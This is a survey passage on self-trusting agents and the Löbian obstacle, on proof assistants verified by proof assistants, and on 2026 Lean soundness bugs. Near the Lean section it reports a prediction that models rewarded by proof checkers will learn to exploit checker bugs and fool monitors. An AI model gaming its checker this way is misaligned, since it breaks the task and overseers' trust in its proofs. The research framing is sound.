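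They next planned to build a toy model of agents that reason about their own modifications. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI safety, recommended a $36,750 grant for it, according to Revathi Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*. Until then, the proposed ways around the Löbian obstacle had existed mainly as proofs on paper. The project was also meant to interest the developers of proof assistants in the problem.

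Kumar and Fallenstein worked in Botworld, a simulated grid of cells in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. They aimed to construct a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design, which has the suggester and default action described in the previous section. "Safe" might mean, for instance, that a certain robot is never destroyed.

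By January 2017, they had formalised Botworld in HOL, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. They had run into two main difficulties.

The first was how the agent runs its suggester. The suggester's code was inserted directly into the agent's program. The simplest method would have been to treat the suggester as data and pass it to an `eval` function, but the agent was to be written in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, and a verified `eval` for CakeML was still a research problem.

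The second difficulty was the number of definitions needed. A proof that a new agent is safe has to refer to Botworld, the agent's goal and the machinery of model polymorphism, so inner HOL needs its own copy of all these definitions. The 2015 program's running time grows faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had started on a replacement that would state as many definitions as possible as axioms, instead of repeating the construction behind each one.

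They still thought the agent was possible, but that it would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into CakeML and the other tools the project depended on.

The team did not finish the agent. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar, by then a researcher at DeepMind, called the proof about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the infrastructure and learned what a prototype would take.

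### Later uses of the code

In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach built on the description of inner HOL to prove the consistency of a version of HOL in which one constant can have separate definitions at different types. They used the syntax and general tools of Kumar and his colleagues, but not the reflection principle.

The definition of LCA reappears in *svenvs*, a 2026 project by a developer who uses the name emberian. The system, built in HOL4, lets a program modify itself, and even the proof checker, only with a proof. Many changes to the checker need no reflection principle. If a new inference rule only shortens proofs that the old rules could already produce, one can show this directly.

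For a checker with a stronger logic, however, emberian's system relies on an unproved assumption, isolated in a single definition. The developer says the LCA part of Fallenstein and Kumar's code is the way to prove it, but has not done so because running that code takes too much processor time and memory.

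## Type theory formalised inside type theory (2006 to 2026)

Fallenstein and Kumar took their description of inner HOL from a longer effort to verify proof assistants with proof assistants. A proof checker can accept a false theorem because its logic is inconsistent or because its program doesn't follow that logic. By Gödel's theorem, proving a logic consistent requires a theory that goes beyond it in some respect, but proving that a program follows the logic's rules doesn't require such a theory.

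### Programs as data

To reason about a language inside a proof assistant, we first represent its programs as elements of a data type. Gödel used numbers for this, but syntax trees are easier to work with, and dependent types can exclude ill-typed programs from the start. For example, a small inner language might have three kinds of type: top, which has one element; bot, which has none; and A ⇒ B, the type of functions from A to B.

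In the outer language, say Agda, these descriptions of types form an ordinary data type Ty. For each T in Ty, a second data type □T contains the syntax trees of inner programs of type T. One constructor represents applying a function to an input. It takes a tree in □(A ⇒ B) and a tree in □A and returns a tree in □B. No constructor applies a function to an input of the wrong type, so no tree represents an ill-typed program.

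An interpretation function then sends each description to the thing it describes. On types it is

⟦top⟧ = ⊤,  ⟦bot⟧ = ⊥,  ⟦A ⇒ B⟧ = ⟦A⟧ → ⟦B⟧,

where the right-hand sides are real types of Agda. On programs, it sends the tree for "f applied to a" to ⟦f⟧ ⟦a⟧, and it has a similar equation for every other constructor. (A program with free variables gets a value once one supplies values for the variables.) The result is a function of type □T → ⟦T⟧ for every T. With bot as T, it turns any inner program of type bot into an element of ⊥. This is a proof, written in Agda, that the inner language is consistent. A theory with one more universe can show in the same way that the levels below are sound.

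### Löb's theorem in twelve lines

In *Löb’s Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein added provability to such a language. Their smallest version has only function types and a type box T, which is the inner language's own type of syntax trees of type T. It has a single constructor for programs, which is Löb's theorem:

löb : □(box X ⇒ X) → □X.

The constructor takes the tree of an inner program that turns syntax trees of type X into values of type X. It returns the tree of an inner program of type X. The interpretation function needs two new equations:

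⟦box T⟧ = □T  
⟦löb f⟧ = ⟦f⟧ (löb f)

In the second equation, ⟦f⟧ is a function from □X to ⟦X⟧ and löb f is an element of □X, so the right-hand side has type ⟦X⟧, as required. The interpretation function calls itself only on f, which is a smaller tree than löb f, and passes löb f to ⟦f⟧ as data without interpreting it. Agda can therefore verify that the function terminates, even though löb f occurs on both sides of the equation.

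The twelve-line proof shows that the language remains consistent with Löb's theorem added as a constructor. It does not derive the theorem from weaker rules. Each equation interprets a constructor regardless of how its arguments were built, and any language with an interpretation of this kind can add löb as a constructor and remain consistent.

A second version, about a hundred lines long, derives the theorem from self-reference. It assumes a constructor for quines, which are programs that print their own source code. For any X, the constructor gives an inner type H with conversions in both directions between H and box H ⇒ X. H serves as the sentence ψ in the usual proof of Löb's theorem, and the rest of that proof is unchanged.

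A third version builds H from an operation that adds a level of quotation. A quine needs a template, a syntax tree with a hole for a copy of the template itself. The template's type has to specify what fits the hole, which is another syntax tree with a hole, whose type has to do the same, so the type would be infinite. Gross and colleagues avoided this by pairing each tree with a description of its hole, so that all such pairs have the same type. They left open how to do the same for Martin-Löf's theory with quotation defined inside the theory instead of assumed.

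These proofs are short partly because quoting a program and combining quoted programs are also constructors. For ordinary arithmetic, somebody has to define provability as a formula and prove the derivability conditions D1 to D3. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) report in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* that the only existing machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem was one Lawrence Paulson had written in the proof assistant Isabelle. They extended it to Löb's theorem.

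They also looked for a shorter route in Rocq. It uses an axiom that every function f on the natural numbers has an arithmetical formula with which PA proves the correct value of f(n) for each n. This axiom quickly gives Gödel's first theorem and a formula Pr such that PA proves φ exactly when it proves Pr(φ). But it does not give Löb's theorem, because it only concerns what PA proves about each number separately, and D2 and D3 are implications that PA itself has to prove. Bailitis and colleagues therefore went back to defining provability in detail, with extra symbols for lists, and checked D1 and D2 for that definition.

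Löb's theorem can also help an agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. If φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □φ → φ follows from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, φ is provable, and the two copies cooperate. Gross and colleagues checked this argument in Agda. The argument works because FairBot makes φ true when it finds a proof of φ. An agent that wants to trust its successor needs reflection for statements about the world, and finding a proof of such a statement does not make it true.

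### Why the inner language has no interpreter for itself

With top and bot back in the language, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem holds for the inner language. An inner proof of the language's own consistency would be a tree g in □(box bot ⇒ bot), and löb g would then be in □bot. But □bot is already known to be empty, by the interpretation function, so g does not exist.

A self-interpreter that works at every type would give a tree in □(box X ⇒ X) for every X. When X is bot, that tree would again be g, so no such interpreter exists.

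The function ⟦·⟧ interprets the inner language, but it is defined in Agda rather than in that language. The inner language has no universes and handles its own types only as syntax trees, so U₀ is large enough to hold the meanings of all its types.

Two Python programs in the paper show why truth cannot replace provability. The first computes the type "if this type has a syntax tree, then X". It quotes its own code, applies □ to the quotation and stops. The second computes the type "if this type has an element, then X", which requires evaluating the quotation. The quoted code is the program itself, so the evaluation never ends.

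In 2016, Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg published a self-interpreter for System Fω, an extension of System F with functions from types to types. Every program in Fω terminates, so their result seems to contradict the theorem. Gross and colleagues discussed this with Brown and traced the difference to the way each side represents types. The Agda language has syntax trees for types as well as for programs. Brown and Palsberg's representation has syntax trees only for programs and labels each one with a real type. There are two ways to write Löb's constructor for such a representation, and neither works:

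- **□(□X → X) → □X.** The data type □ now occurs to the left of an arrow in the type of its own constructor. Agda rejects such definitions because they can lead to programs that run forever.
- **□(X → X) → □X.** The interpretation would have to produce an element of X from any function of type X → X. From the identity function on ⊥, it would produce an element of ⊥.

Without Löb's theorem, the argument against self-interpreters does not work. An agent whose theory includes arithmetic cannot avoid the argument in this way, because the theory can already represent all its own formulas through Gödel numbering.

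### HOL verified in HOL

Full-size proof assistants are harder to verify than these small languages. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) verifies most of the logical core of HOL Light, an LCF-style system whose kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml. He mentions that earlier versions of HOL had errors in both the logic and the code.

The error in the logic was that early versions allowed a constant to be defined by a formula containing a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type. Suppose c is defined as "any two elements of α are equal", where α is a type variable. Then c is true when α is a one-element type and false when α is the type of truth values. Since c is a single constant, it follows that true equals false.

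The errors in the code involved renaming variables. In HOL, variables with the same name but different types are different variables. The function λx:bool. (x:α) therefore ignores its input and returns the other variable x, whose type is α. A program that replaces α with bool must first rename one of the variables. Otherwise the result is λx:bool. (x:bool), which returns its input.

Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, Harrison proved two theorems close to it.

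- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent. The axiom provides a type that is larger than ℕ and also larger than the power set of any set smaller than itself. In set theory, V(ω + ω) is large enough.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. Without that axiom, the type of individuals may have just one element. Every type built from it is then finite, and all of them fit inside one infinite set.

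The two proofs differ only in their first and last steps. The second is good evidence about the code, even though it may seem to be about a logic nobody uses. Almost all the coding errors in HOL systems had involved renaming, and such an error produces a contradiction whether or not there is an infinite type.

A bug in HOL Light might have let through a false proof of these theorems, but Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would appear in just this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs for checking in Isabelle, whose code is organised quite differently. The verification itself had larger gaps. Harrison left out the rules for definitions, where the error with c had occurred, and translated the OCaml code into HOL by hand. He also knew that OCaml allowed programs to change the text of a string after creating it, so finished theorems were not fully protected.

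Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added the rules for definitions and closed much of the gap between the logic and the code. Their argument has three layers:

1. The inference rules are sound, so they lead from true statements only to true statements.
2. A set of functions in HOL, modelled closely on HOL Light's code, produces only theorems that the rules allow.
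3. A tool translates these functions into CakeML and proves, for each one, that the translation behaves in the same way.

Any theorem the resulting CakeML kernel produces is therefore true according to the semantics. Harrison's extra axiom has become a hypothesis about μ, the type whose elements serve as sets. Only the consistency of HOL with infinity, not soundness, requires such a type to exist.

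Formalising these arguments also exposed mistakes in earlier work that people had checked only by reading. Kumar and colleagues found several mistakes in an older formal description of HOL's semantics. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach based their consistency proof on a published one, in which they found and repaired two mistakes involving variable names and substitution.

Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis had already taken code verification further for Milawa, a prover with a weaker logic. They used HOL4 to prove that the machine code that runs Milawa prints only true theorems. HOL is strong enough to describe all of Milawa's semantics, so they needed no hypothesis about sets.

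Kumar and colleagues suggested that a verified prover could one day check the proof of its own correctness. They said this would come closer to true self-verification than anything achieved so far, but noted that a broken prover might accept an incorrect proof.

In *A deep embedding of HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) proved that their rules for higher-order logic (HOL) are complete, meaning that the rules prove every formula that is true in all Henkin models, in which a function type need not contain every function. They believe this is the first machine-checked completeness proof for HOL inside HOL. Their logic has no axiom of infinity, so a model with finite types is enough to show that it is consistent.

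### Nuprl inside Rocq

A type theory with universes is harder to interpret than HOL, because its types contain programs and some of its types contain types. In *Towards a Formally Verified Proof Assistant*, Anand and Rahli (2014) defined most of Nuprl inside Rocq, then called Coq. They treated each Nuprl type as a relation that holds between two programs when they are equal elements of the type. For example, the type ℕ → ℕ relates two programs if they return equal numbers for equal inputs. They proved that many of Nuprl's inference rules are valid for these relations.

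How many universes this takes depends on what else the outer theory has. Anand and Rahli compared three choices.

| Outer theory | Universe that holds the relations for Nuprl's types |
|---|---|
| Rocq without Prop | U₁ for types in Nuprl's U₀, U₂ for types in its U₁, and so on |
| Agda | U₀ for every Nuprl universe |
| Rocq with Prop | Prop for every Nuprl universe, with an axiom of choice for functions |

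In the first row, the definition of a Nuprl universe quantifies over relations, which moves it up one level. Agda avoids the extra levels because it has induction-recursion, the principle Kovács used in his consistency proof for universe hierarchies. With Prop, a definition can quantify over all relations and stay in Prop. The outer theory is stronger in each case, but the extra strength need not come from another universe. Anand and Rahli mainly avoided using Prop, which is the weakest of these options for Rocq, but wrote their definitions so that most also work with Prop.

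The levels also rise if two type theories are used to verify each other, as Anand and Rahli suggested. If each system models the other's universes one level up, Nuprl's U₀ has a model in Rocq's U₁, which has a model in Nuprl's U₂. Repeating both steps leads to Nuprl's U₄. Each universe is justified only by a higher one, so the process avoids the circularity that Gödel's theorem rules out, but it has no final level. Anand and Rahli carried out only one direction, modelling Nuprl in Rocq.

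### Type checkers for Rocq and Lean

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to verify Rocq's type checker in Rocq. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021), it includes a formal description of Rocq's type theory and proofs that the order of computation does not affect the result, that computation preserves types, and that every well-typed program has a most general type. It also includes a type checker proved to accept a program exactly when the program is well-typed.

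All this depends on normalisation, the property that the programs inside types terminate. The checker compares types by running those programs, so it is guaranteed to give an answer only if they terminate. MetaRocq assumes normalisation for the theory it describes, as *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes. Rocq could hardly prove it, because normalisation would imply that Rocq's theory is consistent (a proof of ⊥ never reaches a normal form). MetaRocq therefore verifies that the checker follows the rules, but gives no new reason to believe that the rules are consistent.

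For smaller theories, people have proved normalisation instead of assuming it. In 1997, Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner verified a small but complete proof assistant for the Calculus of Constructions, a theory without a hierarchy of universes. Two years later, Barras extended the theory with inductive types and a hierarchy of predicative universes, but assumed normalisation. In 2018, Paweł Wieczorek and Dariusz Biernacki verified in Rocq an algorithm that computes normal forms for a version of Martin-Löf's theory.

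*Martin-Löf à la Coq* also gives a working type checker for a Martin-Löf theory with functions, pairs, numbers, equality and one universe. The proof that the checker is correct and always terminates needs no extra axioms or impredicative universe. It uses several of Rocq's predicative universes, so the outer theory has more levels than the inner one.

A conversion checker, a program that compares types, can be reliable even if nobody has proved that it always terminates. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) argues that the most important property is injectivity: if Πx:A. B and Πx:A′. B′ are equal types, then A equals A′ and B equals B′. Properties of this kind are enough to prove most of what one wants to know about the checker, and normalisation is needed mainly to show that it terminates.

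Injectivity is still a problem for Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented a type checker for Lean written in Lean. It can check all of mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official C++ kernel. He proved several basic facts about Lean's rules, such as that replacing a variable with a term of the right type preserves typing. He left injectivity as a conjecture, along with the claim that all types of a term are equal.

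He had earlier published proofs of both, but found a mistake in them. In Lean, whether a term has a given type and whether two types are equal depend on each other. To avoid circularity, the proofs sorted these facts into numbered levels. They assumed that substituting a term from level j into a term from level i would give a result at the larger of i and j, but the result can be as high as i + j.

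The consistency of Lean does not depend on these conjectures. Carneiro had shown that the previous version, Lean 3, is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every finite n, and that result can be reached in a way that avoids the mistake. But Lean 4 added features that the theorem does not cover directly, including a more elaborate treatment of data types. The conjectures matter for proving that the checker is correct, and Carneiro hoped such a proof would later help to justify changes to the kernel.

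### False theorems that real checkers accepted

In December 2013, Rocq users found a bug in the check that programs terminate. The bug made it possible to refute propositional extensionality, the principle that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. This principle is true under the usual set-theoretic interpretation of Prop, so the refutation had to be wrong. Less than a month later, someone found a similar bug in Agda by trying similar definitions. Anand and Rahli, who report both cases, admit that the Nuprl group once added an inconsistent rule to an experimental version after discussing it at length. It is not always clear whether such a mistake is in the logic or in the code, and Harrison remarked that one needs a precise description of the logic to tell.

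Nobody ever reported a bug that made Lean 3's kernel unsound. Carneiro writes that some such bugs got into Lean 4 when its developers extended the kernel to make it faster and more convenient. In July 2026, people found two more within a week, both with help from AI.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. According to the release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.32.1, a malicious program that constructs proofs could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement. The kernel did not reject certain hidden definitions that contained free variables. The attack requires the malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks are already possible. It does not work against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted people or programs.

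The other bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, although it was invalid. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

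The bug involved nested data types, such as a type of trees in which each node holds a list of trees. The kernel handles "list of trees" by replacing it with a temporary type. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), the kernel did not type-check the parts it replaced, so it could accept an expression that took a component out of a value as if the value had a different type. This allowed a proof of False without any axioms, even with the kernel's strictest checks switched on. Carneiro had said in 2024 that his consistency proof did not cover some additions to Lean 4, including nested data types. However, the bug was a missing check in the code, not a contradiction in the theory.

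This bug also got past comparator. It did not affect nanoda, a separate Lean checker written in Rust. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, and according to the release notes for Lean version 4.32.2 (2026), Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. Someone else had independently reported the nanoda bug, and its developers had only just fixed it. Using two independent checkers is a good defence against accidental mistakes, since the same mistake seldom fools both, but it gives less protection against an attacker who can search each checker for weaknesses.

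Some errors lie outside the kernel. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the software security company Trail of Bits, presented a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company had found the error in a function that cuts pieces out of strings.

A few months earlier, kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* had described a flaw in Lean's runtime system, the code that supports Lean programs while they run. If a program tries to read the largest possible number of bytes, the size calculation overflows and the system reserves room for only 23 bytes. The data then overwrites other memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this in a Lean program. Proofs about Lean programs normally assume that the runtime system works correctly.

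Universe levels would not have prevented any of the 2026 errors, because none of them involved a type that was too large for its universe. A stronger outer theory would have helped only if somebody had also used it to verify the faulty code. Correct code does not protect against an inconsistent logic, since a bug-free checker for Martin-Löf's 1971 theory would still accept Girard's proof of ⊥.

An agent that accepts a successor because of a formal proof faces both risks, and it may also face a determined opponent. If developers train a model by rewarding it when a proof checker accepts its proof, exploiting a bug in the checker earns the same reward as finding a real proof. The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that models trained this way will learn to attack the checker. It warns that a model able to defeat both Lean's kernel and the systems that monitor the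 model could probably deceive many people too.

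## Self-trust without levels (2001 to 2026)

Levels let a theory trust weaker theories but never itself. Löb's theorem forces this limit only if the theory can reason about its own proofs well enough to satisfy the derivability conditions D1 to D3, and only if trust means the exact statement □φ → φ. Several researchers have tried to do without one of these two premises.

### Theories too weak for Löb's theorem

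The proof of Löb's theorem combines proofs into longer ones, so it works inside a theory only if the theory can prove that the longer proofs exist. The computer scientist Dan Willard studied theories that cannot always prove this. His 2001 paper *Self-Verifying Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and the Tangibility Principle* is part of a long series on "self-justifying" theories, which are consistent even though they have an axiom stating their own consistency.

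PA proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's theories prove at most one of these facts, and some do not prove that every number has a next one. Repeated multiplication produces large numbers much faster than repeated addition. Starting from 2, n doublings give a number with about n binary digits, while n squarings give one with about 2ⁿ. A theory with multiplication can therefore prove, in a few lines, that there are numbers large enough to code extremely long proofs.

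Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, described where the limits lie. They depend on what counts as a proof:

- **Ordinary proofs**, in which one may conclude χ from φ and φ → χ. Some theories that do not prove that every number has a next one can prove their own consistency in this sense. Work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others showed that natural theories that do prove it cannot.
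- **Semantic tableaux**, which prove a sentence by splitting its negation into cases until each case contains a contradiction. They have no rule for using an earlier theorem as a lemma, so D2 is no longer easy to prove. Some theories in which every sum exists can prove their own consistency in this sense, but natural theories in which every product exists as well cannot.

An agent that used such a theory could give the same theory to any number of successors and prove the theory consistent. But it would lose much of ordinary arithmetic, and it might still not gain the trust it needs. The earlier argument from a successor's consistency to its safety relied on PA's ability to simulate the world up to the moment of a disaster. A theory that cannot prove that large numbers exist may be unable to prove that a record of the simulation exists.

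### Trusting only short proofs

Real agents have limited time and memory, so they might need to trust only proofs below a certain length. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters". For any particular k, T proves □ₖφ → φ by checking every text of up to k characters. If one of them proves φ, T proves φ, and otherwise T proves that □ₖφ is false. But the number of texts grows exponentially with k, so this proof soon becomes too long to write down, and the agent needs a single proof that covers every k.

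Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this runs into the same obstacle. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough.

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some number m, T ⊢ ∀k > m. p(k).

So if T can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then T can already prove p(k) for all large k. The argument follows Löb's proof while counting characters. How fast f must grow depends on how much longer T's proof that a proof exists is than the original proof. Critch expects the two lengths to be roughly proportional in practical systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write k.

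The theorem can also help programs cooperate. The program FairBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent will. Even when it searches only proofs of up to k characters, it cooperates with a copy of itself if k is large enough. Most people expect the two programs to wait for each other until their searches run out. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the question wrong at first.

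### Acting on "assertible" sentences

Another approach keeps arithmetic at full strength but does not require □φ → φ. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adds a predicate to PA, written ■φ here, for "φ is assertible", meaning that φ has a perfect rational justification. One axiom scheme is φ → ■φ. Others make ■ distribute over "and", "or" and "for every", so that ■(∀n φ(n)) is equivalent to ∀n ■φ(n). There is no axiom ■φ → φ, because a justification of φ might itself use that axiom, which would be circular.

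Weaver also drops the assumption that a sentence containing ■ is either true or false. The sentence L, "L is not assertible", shows why both restrictions are needed.

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible. But L implies ■L, which is a contradiction. So L is false, and "L is false" is assertible.
2. With the axiom ■L → L, it would follow from step 1 that L is not assertible. That is L, so the theory would be inconsistent.
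3. If L had to be either assertible or not, step 1 would rule out "not", so L would be assertible along with its negation. The theory would then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

A further axiom states that the other axioms are assertible. The theory can then go through any of its own proofs line by line and show that every line is assertible, which gives

□φ → ■φ for every φ,

where □ means provability in this same theory. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, since nothing leads from ■φ back to φ.

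The agent's rule for acting restores trust by letting ■φ permit any action that φ would permit. Unlike an agent that reasons in PA, Weaver's agent can therefore act when an assistant with the same theory reports that it has proved φ. Letting the agent act on □φ would also cover this case, but it would not cover, for example, a case where the agent has proved "φ or □φ" without knowing which holds. In Weaver's theory, φ and □φ each imply ■φ, so the agent can still act.

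The rule is safe if the theory starts from true arithmetic axioms. Weaver proves that in that case the theory never proves ■φ for a false arithmetic sentence φ. Consistent axioms are not enough, since a theory that starts from PA with ¬Con(PA) proves ■(0 = 1). The agent cannot itself prove ■(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because with □φ → ■φ it could then prove its own consistency. Nuprl's reflection rule was in much the same position.

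A successor that performs actions is harder to approve than an assistant that only reports theorems. To handle such successors, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The i-th agent performs b only after proving that do(b) implies G with κᵢ copies of ■ in front. The statement the second agent must prove therefore has one fewer ■ than the first agent's. When the first agent reasons about a proof that the second will find, the step from □ to ■ adds the missing copy, so the first can approve the second. The sequence of agents is infinite, and they all use the same theory.

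The drawback is that the constants cannot all be ordinary numbers, since a sequence of ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever. The arithmetic is still consistent, because any single proof uses only finitely many of the constants. However, Weaver assumes without proof that the two main theorems also hold for the enlarged theory. The agents may also procrastinate about pressing a button that has no deadline, since each can approve handing over to the next as long as it can prove that the next one will do something.

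### Consistency as an infinite list

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can prove its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. He objects to expressing consistency as the single sentence Con(PA), "for every n, n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The axioms of PA also hold in structures that contain infinite numbers besides the ordinary ones, and there "every n" includes the infinite numbers, which do not code real proofs. He therefore states consistency as an infinite list: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

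A selector proof of the whole list consists of a program s and a proof in PA that, for every n, s(n) is a proof of the n-th sentence. The selector proof for PA, from Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), works as follows.

1. Take any proof D in PA. It is finite, so there is a bound n on the complexity of the formulas in it.
2. PA can define truth for formulas of complexity up to n, though not for all formulas at once.
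3. PA shows, line by line, that every formula in D is true in this sense.
4. 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so D does not prove it.

This brings levels back in another form, because there is a separate definition of truth for every n, and s selects one based on D. No single definition is enough for every D. By a lemma that Artemov credits to Elijah Gadsby, if all the proofs that s produces used the same finite set of axioms, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

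The formal part of a selector proof also gives little evidence of consistency. Weaver describes a much easier way for a theory to prove that every sentence on its own list is provable. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite check proves the n-th sentence. If n does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the n-th sentence. This argument works for inconsistent theories too. Artemov discusses a selector of this kind and excludes it by requiring that a selector come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He replies that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that certain contrived alternatives, which PA can prove, do not.

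The change makes little difference for an agent with a successor. Artemov relies on explicit reflection, the fact that for any particular number t, PA proves "if t codes a proof of φ, then φ". This holds because PA proves φ if t codes a proof of it, and otherwise proves that t does not. But the agent has to approve its successor's proofs before anyone has found them, so it needs the statement with a variable in place of t, and Löb's theorem still applies to that version. Selector proofs also add no theorems to PA, so they do not permit the agent any new action.

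Selector proofs are useful for comparing theories. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) shows that PA has selector proofs of consistency for some stronger theories, which add weakened "slow" consistency statements to PA. PA has none for any theory that contains both PA and Con(PA).

### Proving that a proof will exist

In one small example, an agent needs only a proof for each case. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, considers a program that may be asked whether it wants some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. The program and all its successors should accept the chocolate.

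A program is good if, in every chain of successors that starts with it, each program accepts the chocolate. The obvious design accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor Y if it finds a proof that Y is good. This program does not accept itself, because it would have to prove, for every Y, that if Y is provably good then Y is good. If it could prove this for a Y that refuses chocolate, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that Y is good, which is false.

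Payor changes the definition so that X is good* if it accepts the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, □(Y is good*). The definition refers to itself only inside □, so it can be constructed like the sentence ψ in Löb's proof. The new program accepts Y if it finds a proof that Y is good*. To accept itself, it has to prove that whenever it accepts Y, □(Y is good*). This is its own rule for accepting Y, so it accepts itself and any number of later copies without a change of theory. It also accepts the program with the obvious design.

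The theory proves a weaker statement about each successive program. It proves that the first program accepts the chocolate. For the second, it proves only that there is a proof of acceptance, and for the third, only that there is a proof that such a proof exists. Someone outside the theory who trusts it can conclude that all the programs accept the chocolate.

The new program still rejects a harmless variant that accepts Y once it proves that "Y is good*" is provable. To accept the variant, the program would have to infer □(Y is good*) from □□(Y is good*), which is reflection again. Payor calls the method brittle and says someone else proposed the idea 13 years earlier. He wants a theory where such definitions arise without being designed by hand and an agent can trust proofs in general.

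### Probabilities that are almost right about themselves

The remaining approaches give up certainty. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P, in place of the truth predicate that Tarski had shown to be impossible. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their argument that little is lost, because people have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain anyway.

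P obeys the usual laws of probability and satisfies a reflection principle: for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates it with the sentence W, "P(W) is less than 30%". If P(W) were below 30%, P would assign probability 100% to that fact, which is W itself, so P(W) would be 100%, a contradiction. If P(W) were above 30%, P would assign probability 100% to W being false, so P(W) would be 0, also a contradiction. P(W) must therefore be exactly 30%. P assigns probability 100% to P(W) being between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it also assigns probability 30% to the false claim that P(W) is below 30%. If P had to assign probability 100% to the exact value, it would assign probability 0 to W, and the contradiction would return.

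*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the proof that such a P exists. The proof pairs each candidate P with the set of all probability functions that assign probability 1 to the facts about P's values required by the reflection principle. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani implies that some P belongs to its own set, but the proof gives no way to compute it. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies the reflection principle, because that leads to a contradiction.

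Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the Löbian obstacle would remain open until someone found a computable version of the system and showed a self-modifying agent using it. The system also turned out to be subject to the procrastination paradox.

### Oracles that toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

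Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. This approach gives up the premise that every question has a fixed answer.

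An agent with such an oracle can reason about equally powerful agents as ordinary parts of its environment, but the oracle does not prevent procrastination. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a line of agents, each of which must press a button unless the oracle answers that a later agent is certain to press it. The oracle can give this answer at every step even if no agent ever presses the button, and every answer still satisfies the oracle's definition. One suggested remedy is to allow only goals for which actions in the distant future make little difference.

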